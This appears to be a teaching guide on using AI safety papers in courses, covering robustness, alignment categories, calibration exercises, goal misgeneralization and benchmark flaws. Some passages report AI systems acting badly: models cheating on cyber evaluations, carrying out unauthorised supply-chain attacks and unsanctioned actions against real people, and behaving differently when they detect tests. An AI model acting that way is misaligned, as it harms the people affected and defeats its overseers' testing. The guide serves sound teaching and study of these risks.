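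In a later eight-week syllabus for the course, *Unsolved Problems* is the only required reading in week 1, alongside a written review of deep learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is optional. From week 3 to week 6, the organisers assigned a section or half a section of *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* each week, paired with a research paper on the same topic. In week 4, for example, students read about anomaly detection and uncertainty together with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which Hendrycks and colleagues had cited in 2021 as evidence that models are overconfident. Students also completed two of four programming assignments.

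So the organisers used the 2021 paper as an overview for the first week and taught the subject from other material. They could expect a lot of their students, since *Intro to ML Safety virtual program* describes an eight-week version for people with a deep learning background. A teacher with only one week can't do the same, but can still pair a short passage on open problems with material that shows a method in use. Hendrycks has since written a textbook, which a later section compares with a survey.

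### A review by an engineer

zeshen, an engineer in the oil and gas industry with some experience of safety work but none of working in ML, took the course soon after its release. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, zeshen describes watching the videos and browsing the review questions. Thomas Woodside, who had helped create parts of the course, added replies within the text of the review.

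This is one person's opinion of an unfinished course. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, covered in a later section, has survey results from a whole group of students. But zeshen's account is more useful for planning a lesson than a score out of ten, because zeshen records exactly where the explanations stopped making sense and asks readers to treat the complaints as ways a participant might misunderstand the material.

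zeshen liked the systematic approach and the idea of several imperfect layers of protection, which was familiar from engineering. The categories were harder to accept. If a model's goals carry over reliably from training to use, zeshen asks, why wouldn't the model be aligned? Woodside does not reply to this question. The answer is that a goal can carry over reliably and still be wrong, as with the vacuum cleaner that empties its bag to earn more points. That is an alignment failure, and more robustness would only make the robot cheat more reliably.

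Goal misgeneralization is harder to classify because the 2021 paper puts it under robustness, while the survey *AI Alignment* puts it under alignment. A reader who commented on the review also found the categories fuzzy and thought the course should have distinguished between the robustness of a system's objective and that of its capabilities. It helps to ask students whether the system lost the skill or used it for something else.

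The table lists some of the other complaints and Woodside's replies. The last column is a judgement about whether each problem comes from the four-part scheme, which a teacher adopts along with the paper, or only from the lectures.

| zeshen's complaint | Woodside's reply | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Many robustness techniques seem specific to image classifiers, and it is unclear how rotating images would help to align a far more powerful AI | Agreed, but they can give insight into what general robustness will require | The lectures. The paper also has examples about malware, trading systems and a digital assistant |
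| Making a classifier robust looks much like making it more capable | The two are anticorrelated, as robust models tend to be less accurate | The lectures, which could have shown both scores for the same model |
| A proxy-gaming detector would only measure how well the programmer had specified the goal | Asking a large group of people is a costly measure and a reward model is a cheap one. It would help a lot to detect automatically when the two diverge | The lectures. The reply is the example they needed |
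| It is unclear what poisoned training data has to do with a deceptive AI | Poisoning can teach a model to do one particular thing in one particular situation, which is perhaps similar to an AI that turns on people when it gets the chance | The lectures, which did not make the connection clear |
| Systemic safety supports other safety measures but is not a barrier itself | Some of it is, such as preventing attackers from stealing secrets or taking over models | The scheme, which puts the surroundings of a system beside properties of the system |
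| Cyberdefence seems to have little to do with aligning AI to human values | Others could steal a responsible developer's models and use them irresponsibly | The scheme, which covers much more than alignment. Students need to hear this at the start |

zeshen also could not see what calibration had to do with safety, since better forecasts seemed only to make a model more powerful. Woodside has no reply here either, but the 2021 paper has one in the opening lines of its calibration passage, where the authors explain that people need to know when to overrule a system. The paper gives the reason for calibration without the measurement, and the lectures left at least one participant with the measurement but not the reason. A student who sees the rain table should therefore read the Motivation passage first.

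### Cyberattacks, then and now

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss cyberattacks under systemic safety. Hacking took specialised skills in 2021, and they warn that this barrier could fall sharply if somebody could fine-tune a leading model (train it further) on hacking. They call the severity of the risk speculative and note that there was very little research on deep learning for cybersecurity. In the appendix, they rate each problem from one to three, giving cybersecurity a two for importance and a three for both neglectedness and tractability.

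The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, now measures this ability directly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an April 2026 test in which an Anthropic model had to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, a task AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model finished 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished any. By May, a newer version had finished 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

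That network was small and weakly defended. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It published the results in December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, though AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

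The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. In July, AISI had also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which raises the question of how a model earned its score.

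Even with these reservations, "speculative" is no longer the right word. The models that solved Zero Energy were general-purpose, so the special fine-tuning that Hendrycks and colleagues imagined may not be necessary. Their economic argument has held up better. They feared that attackers would have more attacks to choose from that take almost no effort. A successful run cost $168, which is an easy figure to discuss in class.

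The cybersecurity category has also become a problem, because an attack that no one asked for is a failure of alignment as well as a threat to cybersecurity. In the 2021 passage, the attackers are people who use ML. But AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or suppliers it relies on. AISI also disclosed an incident in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. The 2022 course announcement had already mentioned that misaligned systems might spread through cyberattacks.

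Other passages will also be out of date. Teachers can quickly find doubtful claims by searching an excerpt for "current", "currently" and "future" and checking each sentence that contains one of these words. The Motivation passages seem likely to last longer than the Directions, because a reason to care about a problem can still hold after any number of attempts to solve it.

### What to assign

Even students with time for the whole paper would probably learn more from an excerpt and some exercises. This selection includes something from each of the four problems:

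- the introduction, with the wet-floor footnote from the appendix
- the Motivation passage on Black Swans (Section 2.1), with its odd stop signs
- both passages on calibration (Section 3.2.1)
- both passages on proxy gaming (in Section 4.3)
- both passages on cybersecurity (Section 5.1)

The reading is roughly 2,300 words, which should take 18 minutes at 130 words a minute and 35 minutes at 65. It avoids the *p*-norm and leaves out the passage on value clarification, which proposes building systems that do philosophy at an expert level. That idea is interesting but confusing in the first week.

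The excerpt needs four additions, the first of which is a short note on vocabulary. In its proxy-gaming passage, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" uses the term "learned utility function" for something that does the same job as a reward model. It also describes a "human approval" proxy, and RLHF is an example of training on one. The passage doesn't mention RLHF by name, so students who have used a chatbot may not realise that the passage applies to chatbots.

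The second is the rain table, followed by a problem about an image classifier that labels 400 photographs. The classifier is 60% confident about 100 of them and gets 57 right, 80% confident about another 100 and gets 70 right, and 95% confident about the remaining 200 and gets 170 right. Students should find gaps between confidence and accuracy of 3, 10 and 10 points, and a calibration error of 8.25 points. They could then say what they would expect if the next 400 photographs came from a country absent from the training data. For further reading, *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) introduces uncertainty in ML more broadly. *Uncertainty Quantification*, a lecture by Zollo (2025), covers image classifiers and then language models, which are harder.

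The third is a sorting exercise on robustness and alignment. Students classify the failures of three hypothetical vacuum cleaners: one that can't find the dirt in a dark room, one that empties its bag to collect the same dirt again, and one that cleaned properly in training but only polishes the hallway in a new house. The first is a robustness failure and the second is an alignment failure. Students will probably disagree about the third, and the teacher can explain that researchers also disagree about how to classify such failures.

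The last is half a page on the 2026 cyber tests, including reservations about them. Students use it to rewrite the cybersecurity passage, deciding which sentences to keep or change and whether the problem still deserves an importance rating of only two.

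## Teaching from AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey (2023)

Students who have read the 2021 open-problem paper know why researchers worry about backdoors or proxy gaming, but they have seen few of the existing methods. *AI Alignment* covers so many that a beginner needs a way to sort them. The survey's scheme has two parts that are easy to confuse: four objectives, which describe an aligned system, and four areas of research, which describe the work toward building one.

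### Four objectives and a cycle

In an invented example that illustrates both parts, a company is building a chatbot to help schoolchildren with homework and wants it to give hints but never full answers.

The objectives are robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). The chatbot is robust if it still gives only hints when a pupil tries a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's training. It is interpretable if people can find out why it gave a particular hint. *AI Alignment* also includes honesty under interpretability, because a system that conceals its reasons may mislead testers who only watch what it does. The chatbot is controllable if staff can correct it or switch it off without resistance, and can supervise it even on questions they could not answer themselves. Ethicality requires, for instance, that it help all pupils equally well. The survey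 treats all four objectives as means of achieving alignment.

The areas of research fit together as a cycle. For the homework chatbot, one round might go like this:

1. The company writes down its *alignment requirements*, meaning which kinds of robustness and so on it wants, in which settings, and how it will measure them. It decides that no more than 1 in 100 replies to a set of English-language maths questions may give away the answer.
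2. Teachers compare pairs of replies, and training favours the kind they prefer. This is *learning from feedback*. It takes the questions as given and deals only with how to judge and improve the replies.
3. The company considers whether the good behaviour will last when the questions change, and adds history questions and attempts at cheating to the training data. This is *learning under distribution shift*.
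4. Testers try to make the chatbot misbehave, which researchers call red teaming. They find that it gives full answers to anyone who writes in Polish. This is part of *assurance*.
5. An outside auditor reviews the tests, and the school authority makes rules for using the chatbot. This is *governance*, which in the survey includes what governments, companies and third parties do. The survey's reason for including it is that assurance alone cannot account for everything that happens in real use.
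6. The company changes its requirements to cover other languages, and the next round of training begins.

Steps 2 and 3 are *forward alignment*, which produces the trained system. Steps 4 and 5 are *backward alignment*, which checks and governs the system and leads to the new requirements in step 6.

A student can classify unfamiliar research by asking which step it would change. A better way of collecting teachers' judgements belongs in step 2, a method for reading a model's internal workings in step 4, and a proposal to license chatbots in step 5. The 2021 paper's list of problems doesn't give beginners a place for each new method.

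The scheme also helps with two terms that students will soon meet when they read about alignment online. *Outer alignment* is the match between what the designers want and the task or reward they specify. *Inner alignment* is the match between that specification and the goal that the system's behaviour reflects. Outer alignment roughly corresponds to the survey's category of learning from feedback, and inner alignment to learning under distribution shift. The survey reports complaints that people use the older terms to mean different things. An advantage of its own categories is that each is a kind of work a student can picture someone doing.

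### Where the scheme strains

According to the survey's introduction, its four objectives and four areas of research are "not in one-to-one correspondence", though a student might expect them to be. A table in *AI Alignment* lists methods and practices in 24 rows and marks the objectives each one serves, either mainly or secondarily. Most rows have marks under more than one objective. Here are five of them.

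| Method or practice | Area | Main objectives | Secondary objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Learning from feedback | Controllability, ethicality | Robustness |
| Adversarial training | Learning under distribution shift | Robustness | Controllability |
| Red teaming | Assurance | Robustness, ethicality | Controllability |
| Interpretability research | Assurance | Interpretability | Controllability |
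| Government action | Governance | All four | None |

The last row is the least informative because all five governance rows in the full table have a mark for every objective. It doesn't show students what an audit can do that a law cannot. The other rows make good discussion questions. For example, students could guess the marks for RLHF before seeing them, then explain why RLHF might make a system more robust.

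Interpretability appears as both an objective and a method, which makes a sentence such as "interpretability improves controllability" confusing. The sentence means that research into how a model works can help people control it. Red teaming is hard to classify because finding a prompt that breaks a chatbot is backward alignment, but adding that prompt to the training data is forward alignment, and the same team may do both in an afternoon. The survey acknowledges this overlap in a footnote, along with the fact that interpretability can also help people give feedback during training.

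The words "forward" and "backward" cause a misunderstanding that has reached the research literature. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, adopt the distinction and credit the survey for it. They define forward alignment as work done during training and before deployment, and backward alignment as changes to a trained model during or after deployment. But in the survey, backward alignment happens at every stage, including before and during training. Red teaming a half-trained model therefore counts as backward alignment in the survey but not under the later definition. Students are likely to read "backward" as "afterwards" too. A teacher could avoid the problem by saying "training" and "checking and governing" and mentioning the official names once.

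Rodemann and colleagues also note that the two are harder to separate in practice than in the scheme. Their example is continual learning, in which developers keep training a model as its surroundings change, so training has no clear end.

The survey's four areas also do not distinguish where the target of training comes from. Developers can train a model on people's observed preferences, as in RLHF, or on principles written in advance. Rodemann and colleagues mainly argue for written principles, because the people whose preferences a developer collects may differ from the people the system will affect, and collecting more data from the same kind of people does not remove that bias. In the homework example, teachers who volunteer to compare replies may be stricter about hints than most teachers. Both kinds of training would come under step 2, so a class that relies on the scheme alone could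 easily overlook the choice between them.

The survey also spreads ethics across its four areas, with research on human values in each, so it has no ethics chapter. The best substitute for students is the overview of human values in section 1.2.3.

### The coin at the end of the level

The abstract of *AI Alignment* describes the survey as a "comprehensive yet beginner-friendly review". The paragraph on goal misgeneralization in section 1.1.2 is a fair test of that description, because the idea is central to the survey and needs no mathematics.

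The paragraph has six sentences and about 165 words, not counting citations. It cites seven publications a total of nine times. It also uses at least six technical terms that the survey has not yet explained: capability generalization, goal generalization, inductive biases, testing distribution, distribution shift and RL (reinforcement learning). The survey explains distribution shift about five pages later.

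The example is a video game called CoinRun, described in one 22-word sentence. According to this sentence, the program playing the game often heads for the end of a level and neglects "relocated coins" during testing. The sentence omits that the coin always lay at the end of the level in training, and the example makes no sense without that fact. Readers can infer from "relocated" that the coin used to be somewhere else, but they have to guess where. Someone who doesn't know could reasonably conclude that the program was just bad at finding coins.

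Here is a version for newcomers, which is slightly shorter than the original paragraph:

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps from left to right past obstacles. Researchers trained a program to play it and rewarded the program whenever the character reached a coin. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right-hand end, so the program could earn the same reward by looking for the coin or by running to the end, and nothing in training showed which it had learned. When the researchers moved the coin, the character still got past the obstacles but often ignored the coin and ran to the end. The program had kept its skills but was pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. The reward was correct, since the program earned it only for reaching the coin, but the training levels never separated the coin from the end of the level.

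A small table helps students see why nobody noticed the problem in training.

| What the program learned to do | Coin at the end (training) | Coin somewhere else (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the coin | Gets the reward | Gets the reward |
| Run to the end | Gets the reward | Usually misses the coin and gets nothing |

While training the program, the researchers could see only the middle column, where the two rows are identical. Students can then say what they would change. The obvious answer is to vary the coin's position during training, which belongs in step 3 of the cycle, where developers widen the range of situations a system learns from.

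The rewritten version leaves out why a program might learn the wrong goal when both goals fit the training data equally well. Every learning method has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others, and running right may be easier to learn than recognising a coin. The rewritten version also leaves out the original's point that the problem is not limited to reinforcement learning. A teacher can add both points once students have understood the game.

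The survey's preceding paragraphs discuss reward hacking, using the same boat-racing game as the 2021 paper. Beginners confuse the two failures because both end with a program doing something silly in a video game. They can tell them apart by checking the program's score. The boat scores highly without racing properly, so the score was a poor measure of what the designers wanted. When the coin has moved, the program that runs to the end scores badly, so there was nothing wrong with the score.

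One paragraph is a small sample, and other parts of the survey are easier. The LessWrong reader who called *AI Alignment* a grab bag praised its explanations of scalable oversight. Section 1.2.1, five pages later, explains goal misgeneralization better, using the example of a system that learns to win people's approval instead of doing what they want. Students who read it first will understand the idea before they reach the citations.

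Some passages are also confusing because they misuse terms. The paragraph on untruthful output describes models that give worse answers to users who seem less educated. A footnote to that sentence calls the behaviour sandbagging, but the next sentence calls it sycophancy, which usually means telling people what they want to hear. An expert would notice the slip, but a beginner would probably learn the wrong definition.

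The survey suits the audience described in its announcement, AI researchers who are new to alignment. They know what a test distribution is and can guess details the survey leaves out, such as where the coin was in its example. For readers with less background, only the better passages are "beginner-friendly", and the teacher has to choose them.

### Versions, website and journal article

The survey, which runs to more than 50 pages, first appeared as a preprint at the end of October 2023. Version 3, dated 3 January 2024, has a front-page note that the content "will be continually updated", and version 4, with significant changes, followed within about two months. Students who find the survey through different links may therefore read different versions, so it is safer to give them a file than a link and to put the version number on the reading list.

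The abstract makes the same promise about the companion website. The GitHub repository for *AI Alignment* was meant as an open platform where readers could ask questions about the survey and talk to each other, and it directs them to the website for everything else. Its developers created it on 1 November 2023 and made their last change the next day, according to a record from May 2025 that also shows no open discussions. The website may still be maintained, but the abandoned repository is a reason to check before sending students there. The quickest check is to look for the newest paper in one of the site's collections. A list that stops in 2024 can still be a good source of older papers, as long as students know where it stops.

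In November 2025, *ACM Computing Surveys* published a shorter version online under the title *AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey*. It has 38 pages and 225 references, and a page in the journal's usual layout holds fewer words than a page of the preprint. If about eight of the 38 pages are references, the remaining text would take a roughly estimated two hours or slightly more to read at 130 words a minute, compared with five and a half hours for the preprint.

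The preprint's contents list shows what a class could lose in a cut of this size. The introduction (pages 3 to 16) takes up about a quarter of the text and covers the scheme, the causes of misalignment and the boundaries of the field. Beginners need this part most, but it would be natural to shorten it for a journal because specialists need it least. Governance, the shortest of the four areas, already has only a few pages. Before choosing the journal version, a teacher should compare its introduction with sections 1.1.2 and 1.2 of the preprint and check whether it keeps the examples as well as the headings.

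The journal version is better for a student who will read a whole survey or cite one in a dissertation, since it is shorter, more recent and will not change. For a class that reads only a few pages, the total length doesn't matter, and the preprint's fuller introduction is more useful. S. Ota presented only chapters 2 and 3 of the *AI Alignment* preprint at a Japanese reading group on artificial general intelligence in January 2024, and those two chapters alone come to about 20 pages.

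### What has dated

Section 1.1.1 of *AI Alignment* describes OpenAI's Superalignment plan as a potential solution for aligning systems smarter than people. The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then use vast amounts of computing power to have it align more advanced systems. OpenAI announced the project in July 2023, set a four-year deadline, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. In May 2024 the project's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

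A student who reads the preprint today would think that the project still exists. The idea behind it is not obsolete, because Leike went on to work on automated alignment research at Anthropic. A teacher should therefore keep the passage, but explain that the team no longer exists and have students discuss the proposal on its merits.

The governance material has aged less obviously. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* correctly reports that the United Kingdom hosted the first global AI Safety Summit, where 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on international cooperation. But this is the latest news in the survey, and a reader could mistake it for the current state of international policy. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and in Paris the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the final statement. The European Union's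 AI Act also came into force in 2024. A student who knows only about Bletchley would probably overestimate how much governments agree.

Some of the technical evidence comes from systems that students will never have used. The survey relies on GPT-3 to show that language models can write convincing disinformation, and on GPT-3.5 to show the limits of their ability to cooperate. It also predicts that future systems may gain access to websites and take actions in the real world, which AI agents now do routinely.

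Sentences that contain a date have lasted better than those in the present tense. The survey cites a poll of researchers from two leading ML conferences of 2021, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad. This still accurately reports what those researchers thought, and a footnote warns that such results may depend on the wording of the question. The present-tense sentence about what Superalignment "aims to build" became false in one week.

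The *International AI Safety Report* is republished to keep it current. Governments agreed at the Bletchley summit to commission it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the international group of experts who write it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Two short updates followed that autumn, and the second full edition came out in February 2026. Each edition is dated, so students can cite a specific one and teachers can see how old it is.

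The difference shows in how the two texts cover systems that behave differently during testing. The main example in *AI Alignment* comes from research on evolutionary algorithms, in which simulated organisms learned to recognise a test and reproduced more slowly while it lasted. The story is memorable, but students may wonder what it has to do with chatbots. The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* describes general-purpose models that can tell tests from real use, and warns that this makes safety testing before release less reliable. In the homework example, the chatbot might give hints to the testers in step 4 but full answers to the pupils.

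The report can't replace the survey, though. It is written for policymakers and covers the risks of general-purpose AI broadly, including misuse and effects on jobs. The survey says more about how training methods work. The report also goes out of date between editions, and by October 2026 the second edition was already eight months old. The simplest arrangement is to take the scheme and methods from the survey and the evidence and policy from the latest edition of the report.

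### What to assign

The best excerpt from the preprint is about 2,200 words long, in this order:

- section 1.2.1 as far as the end of the paragraph on governance, for the cycle and the four areas
- the four paragraphs in section 1.2.2 that explain the objectives
- the first paragraph on reward hacking and the paragraph on goal misgeneralization, both in section 1.1.2

The reading should take 17 minutes at 130 words a minute and 34 minutes at 65. The citations make it look harder than it is, so the teacher should tell students beforehand that they can skip everything in brackets. The reading order differs from the survey's because the later section explains distribution shift, which the earlier one relies on. The teacher should also cross out the names of individual methods, such as Risk Extrapolation and Connectivity-based Fine-tuning, in the paragraph on distribution shift, because the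 survey doesn't explain them there and the argument doesn't depend on them.

The homework chatbot and the CoinRun handout should come before the excerpt. Students could then work through one round of the cycle for a different system, such as a program that sorts job applications. They would write a requirement, choose the feedback and situations to use in training, invent a test that the system fails, and revise the requirement. Instructors should check the revision most carefully, because a student who only writes "train it better" has not understood that backward alignment can change what the developers ask for.

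A second exercise uses three short cases. In the first, a company pays nurses to compare a medical chatbot's answers. In the second, engineers examine a model's inner workings halfway through training and use what they find to correct the feedback. In the third, a country requires an outside audit before a model's release. The first is a straightforward case of learning from feedback, and the third is a straightforward case of governance. The second combines assurance with learning from feedback. Because it happens before deployment, it also tests whether a student still thinks that "backward" means "afterwards".

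For the last exercise, students get the survey's sentences on Superalignment and the Bletchley summit, and the page on safety testing from the newest *International AI Safety Report*. They mark each of the survey's sentences as still true, true but incomplete, or no longer true, and add a date when rewriting the ones that are no longer true. The sheet could also include the survey's sentence on the 2010 Flash Crash, which puts the loss at trillions of dollars. The 2021 paper puts it at one trillion, and students can follow the survey's citation to find out which figure the original research supports.

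## Teaching from Foundational Challenges (2024)

The survey *AI Alignment* gives beginners a category for almost any method, but little sense of how well the methods work. *Foundational Challenges* helps more with this, because it goes through the methods LLM developers already use and explains where each falls short. Its 18 challenges fall into three groups of roughly equal length.

| Group | Challenges | One of the problems |
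|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | 7 | Nobody can fully explain how an LLM picks up a new task from a few examples in a prompt |
| Development and deployment methods | 6 | Training that should remove a harmful ability may only hide it |
| Sociotechnical challenges | 5 | People disagree about whose values an LLM should follow |

Each challenge opens with a paragraph on why the problem matters. Subsections then cover what researchers have tried and what they still don't know, and the challenge ends with a short summary and a numbered list of research questions. The subsections give students the account of existing work that is missing from the 2021 paper.

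*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) accepted Anwar and colleagues' paper on 2 September 2024, after peer review. The notice lists a Survey Certification and an Expert Certification (TMLR, 2024). The Survey Certification is a little surprising, because Anwar and colleagues say they do not attempt a comprehensive survey of any area. Neither certification shows whether the reviewers thought 100 pages was too long or whether beginners could learn from the paper in their view.

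### Which newcomers the paper is for

Anwar and colleagues call "Foundational Challenges" ideal for newcomers, by which they mean researchers who have not worked on safety. They expect readers of the technical parts to know as much as a first-year graduate student. An undergraduate who sees only the recommendation will wrongly expect an introduction to the subject.

David Krueger and Usman Anwar wrote in their announcement of the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, that the typical reader they had in mind was a first-year PhD student new to LLM safety.

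Anwar and colleagues call the paper ideal because of its many references, concrete research directions and in-depth discussion. These help a student choosing a dissertation topic, but not one who has never heard of finetuning.

Even a PhD student should know that Foundational Challenges prioritizes problems that are not speculative and that matter for current and forthcoming LLMs. Krueger and Anwar add that the paper does not focus on existential safety, so a class on whether AI could permanently end human control needs another text.

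The sociotechnical part is less demanding, and Krueger and Anwar recommend its governance section (4.5) as an introduction for anyone who wants to work in governance. A law student could reasonably start there and skip the technical parts.

### A reading plan

The reader's guide suggests an order for people who can't read the whole paper. With a small task at each step, it becomes a plan for a class:

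1. Read the introduction (Section 1). Write down what "alignment", "safety" and "assurance" mean in this paper, since its definition of alignment is narrower than the survey's.
2. Read the openings of Sections 2, 3 and 4, which introduce the three groups. For each group, describe one study that would belong in it.
3. Read the summary tables, which have one row for each challenge. Choose a row and write down a question that it leaves unanswered.
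4. Read that challenge in full, starting with the short summary at the end. Then look for the answer to the question from step 3.

The third step needs a written question because the tables are so condensed that a beginner can repeat an entry without understanding it. For example, according to one row, benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) can't distinguish alignment failures from capability failures.

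In Section 2.2.3, Anwar and colleagues explain that a model may fail a problem because it lacks the ability, or because it has the ability but did not understand or adopt what people wanted. They add that safety training can suppress an ability without removing it. The homework chatbot from the previous section, for example, gives hints and never full answers, so it would score close to zero on an ordinary maths test even if it were good at maths. Anyone who treated that score as a measure of its ability would underestimate what the chatbot could do if a pupil got round its training.

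Short labels can also mislead. A commenter on Krueger and Anwar's announcement objected to the phrase "safety/performance trade-offs", the subject of one of the 18 challenges. The commenter worried that it would shape the thinking of people in governance, most of whom will not read the papers that contain the caveats. A reply mentions slides that gave a paperweight as an example of an "AI system" that maximises safety. The paperweight is a good way to introduce that row of the table, because students can see at once that it gains safety by giving up performance.

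Anwar and colleagues also have a website with one paragraph and the research questions for each challenge. It is a quick way to choose a topic in step 3, but section numbers are better taken from the paper itself, because some on the website differ from those in the journal version. For example, the website's question about which properties of text datasets lead to learning from examples in a prompt refers to Section 2.1.4, but the journal version covers that topic in Section 2.1.5.

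### Working through Section 3.3

Section 3.3, on why evaluations of LLMs mislead, is a good first challenge because students already know a lot about exams. It has about 2,800 words, including 13 research questions, and takes 22 minutes to read at 130 words a minute. Students can ignore its few references to other sections.

Its seven subsections cover different problems, and it helps to ask how each one affects a score. The last column is simplified for teaching.

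| Subsection | Problem | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3.1 | Performance depends on the wording of the prompt, and testers often don't let the model use tools | The model looks less able than it is |
| 3.3.2 | The model has seen the test problems in training | It looks more able |
| 3.3.3 | Developers have trained the model to behave well in simple, familiar tests | It looks safer |
| 3.3.4 | An LLM that marks the answers prefers long answers, answers in a certain position, or its own | Could go either way |
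| 3.3.5 | Human markers have biases too, and some use an LLM to do the work | Could go either way |
| 3.3.6 | Most tests are in English | Failures in other languages go unnoticed |
| 3.3.7 | The task is too difficult for people to check the answer | Hard to tell |

Some of the evidence in the section needs more explanation than it gets. To show the effect of prompting and tools, Anwar and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 53.9% to 84.3%. But the researchers had both used a special prompt and given the model a program that runs code. Instructors could ask students how to separate the two effects. Students would need to test the model with neither change, with only the prompt, with only the program, and with both.

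The evidence on test-set contamination, where test problems appear in the training data, is cleverer but easy to miss. Anwar and colleagues cite a study that tested GPT-4 on problems from a coding website and a mathematics website. The model did better on popular problems if they were online before its training data ended, but popularity made no such difference for later problems.

A popular problem gets copied to more places on the web, so a model is more likely to have seen it in training. Popular problems might also be easier, but then GPT-4 should have done better on the popular ones among the later problems too. It didn't, so memorization is the better explanation. A teacher could give students the two findings and let them work out why the second one matters.

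Removing contaminated data is difficult because content spreads across the internet. Anwar and colleagues report that when a researcher blocked the original websites from which a well-known benchmark took its questions, contamination fell by only 1.5%.

The evidence on targeted training is easier to follow. ChatGPT showed little sign of stereotypes in simple tests but expressed strong ones when researchers asked it to take on a persona. Students will probably recognize this from knowing people who behave well only while someone is checking.

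Undergraduates will need help with several terms:

| Term | What a student needs to know |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Further training that makes a model better at following instructions |
| Canary string | A unique piece of text that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training |
| Influence functions | A way to estimate how much a training example contributed to a particular answer |
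| Goodharting | Optimising for a measure until it no longer measures what it should |
| Constitutional AI | Training in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles |
| Low-resource language | A language with little text available for training |

The *Bradley–Terry model* needs a longer explanation, because it connects the section to RLHF. It gives every answer a score and uses the difference between two scores to predict which answer people will prefer. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, the predicted chance that someone prefers A is

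1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

With scores of 2 and 1, the chance that a person prefers the first answer is about 73%, and with equal scores it is 50%. Reward models commonly learn their scores by fitting this formula to human comparisons. A single score for each answer can't represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also hides disagreement, since an answer that one group loves and another hates may get the same score as one that everyone finds acceptable. Students need to know these limits to make sense of research question 94, which is about finding a better model of how people form preferences.

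The subsection on scalable oversight (3.3.7) is the hardest. One sentence lists six proposed methods, including debate and recursive reward modelling, with almost no explanation of how they work. Graduate students can look up the references, but undergraduates should skip the subsection or read about those methods in the survey first.

### Updating the section with the SWE-bench audits

Section 3.3 dates from 2024, so the models in its examples are old. A more recent case is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of one of the most widely used coding benchmarks.

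Each problem in SWE-bench comes from a real report of a bug or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before programmers fixed the problem, and has to write its own fix. Tests that the model can't see then check whether the fix works and whether it breaks anything else. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining problems were difficult or faulty.

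It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand a particular detail and reject other correct solutions | 35.5% | 49 |
| The tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
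| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In one of the problems, the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name. A programmer who solves the problem but names the function something else will fail. In another problem, the description covers one bug while the tests cover three.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, though students will be tempted to apply it to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, and an unfair test is a common reason to fail, so faulty problems were probably overrepresented. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 in this study. Some of those may have tests so weak that a wrong solution passes, and looking only at problems that models fail is a poor way to find such cases.

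If all 82 faulty problems were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect model would score 83.6%, so 80.9% would be close to the maximum. But a model could score higher than 83.6% if some of the faulty problems can be solved. OpenAI describes them as extremely difficult or impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

Memory is a likely reason. In one case, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the option from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns to see what they remembered. All three reproduced parts of some official solutions or descriptions. Gemini did this for one problem when given only its identification number.

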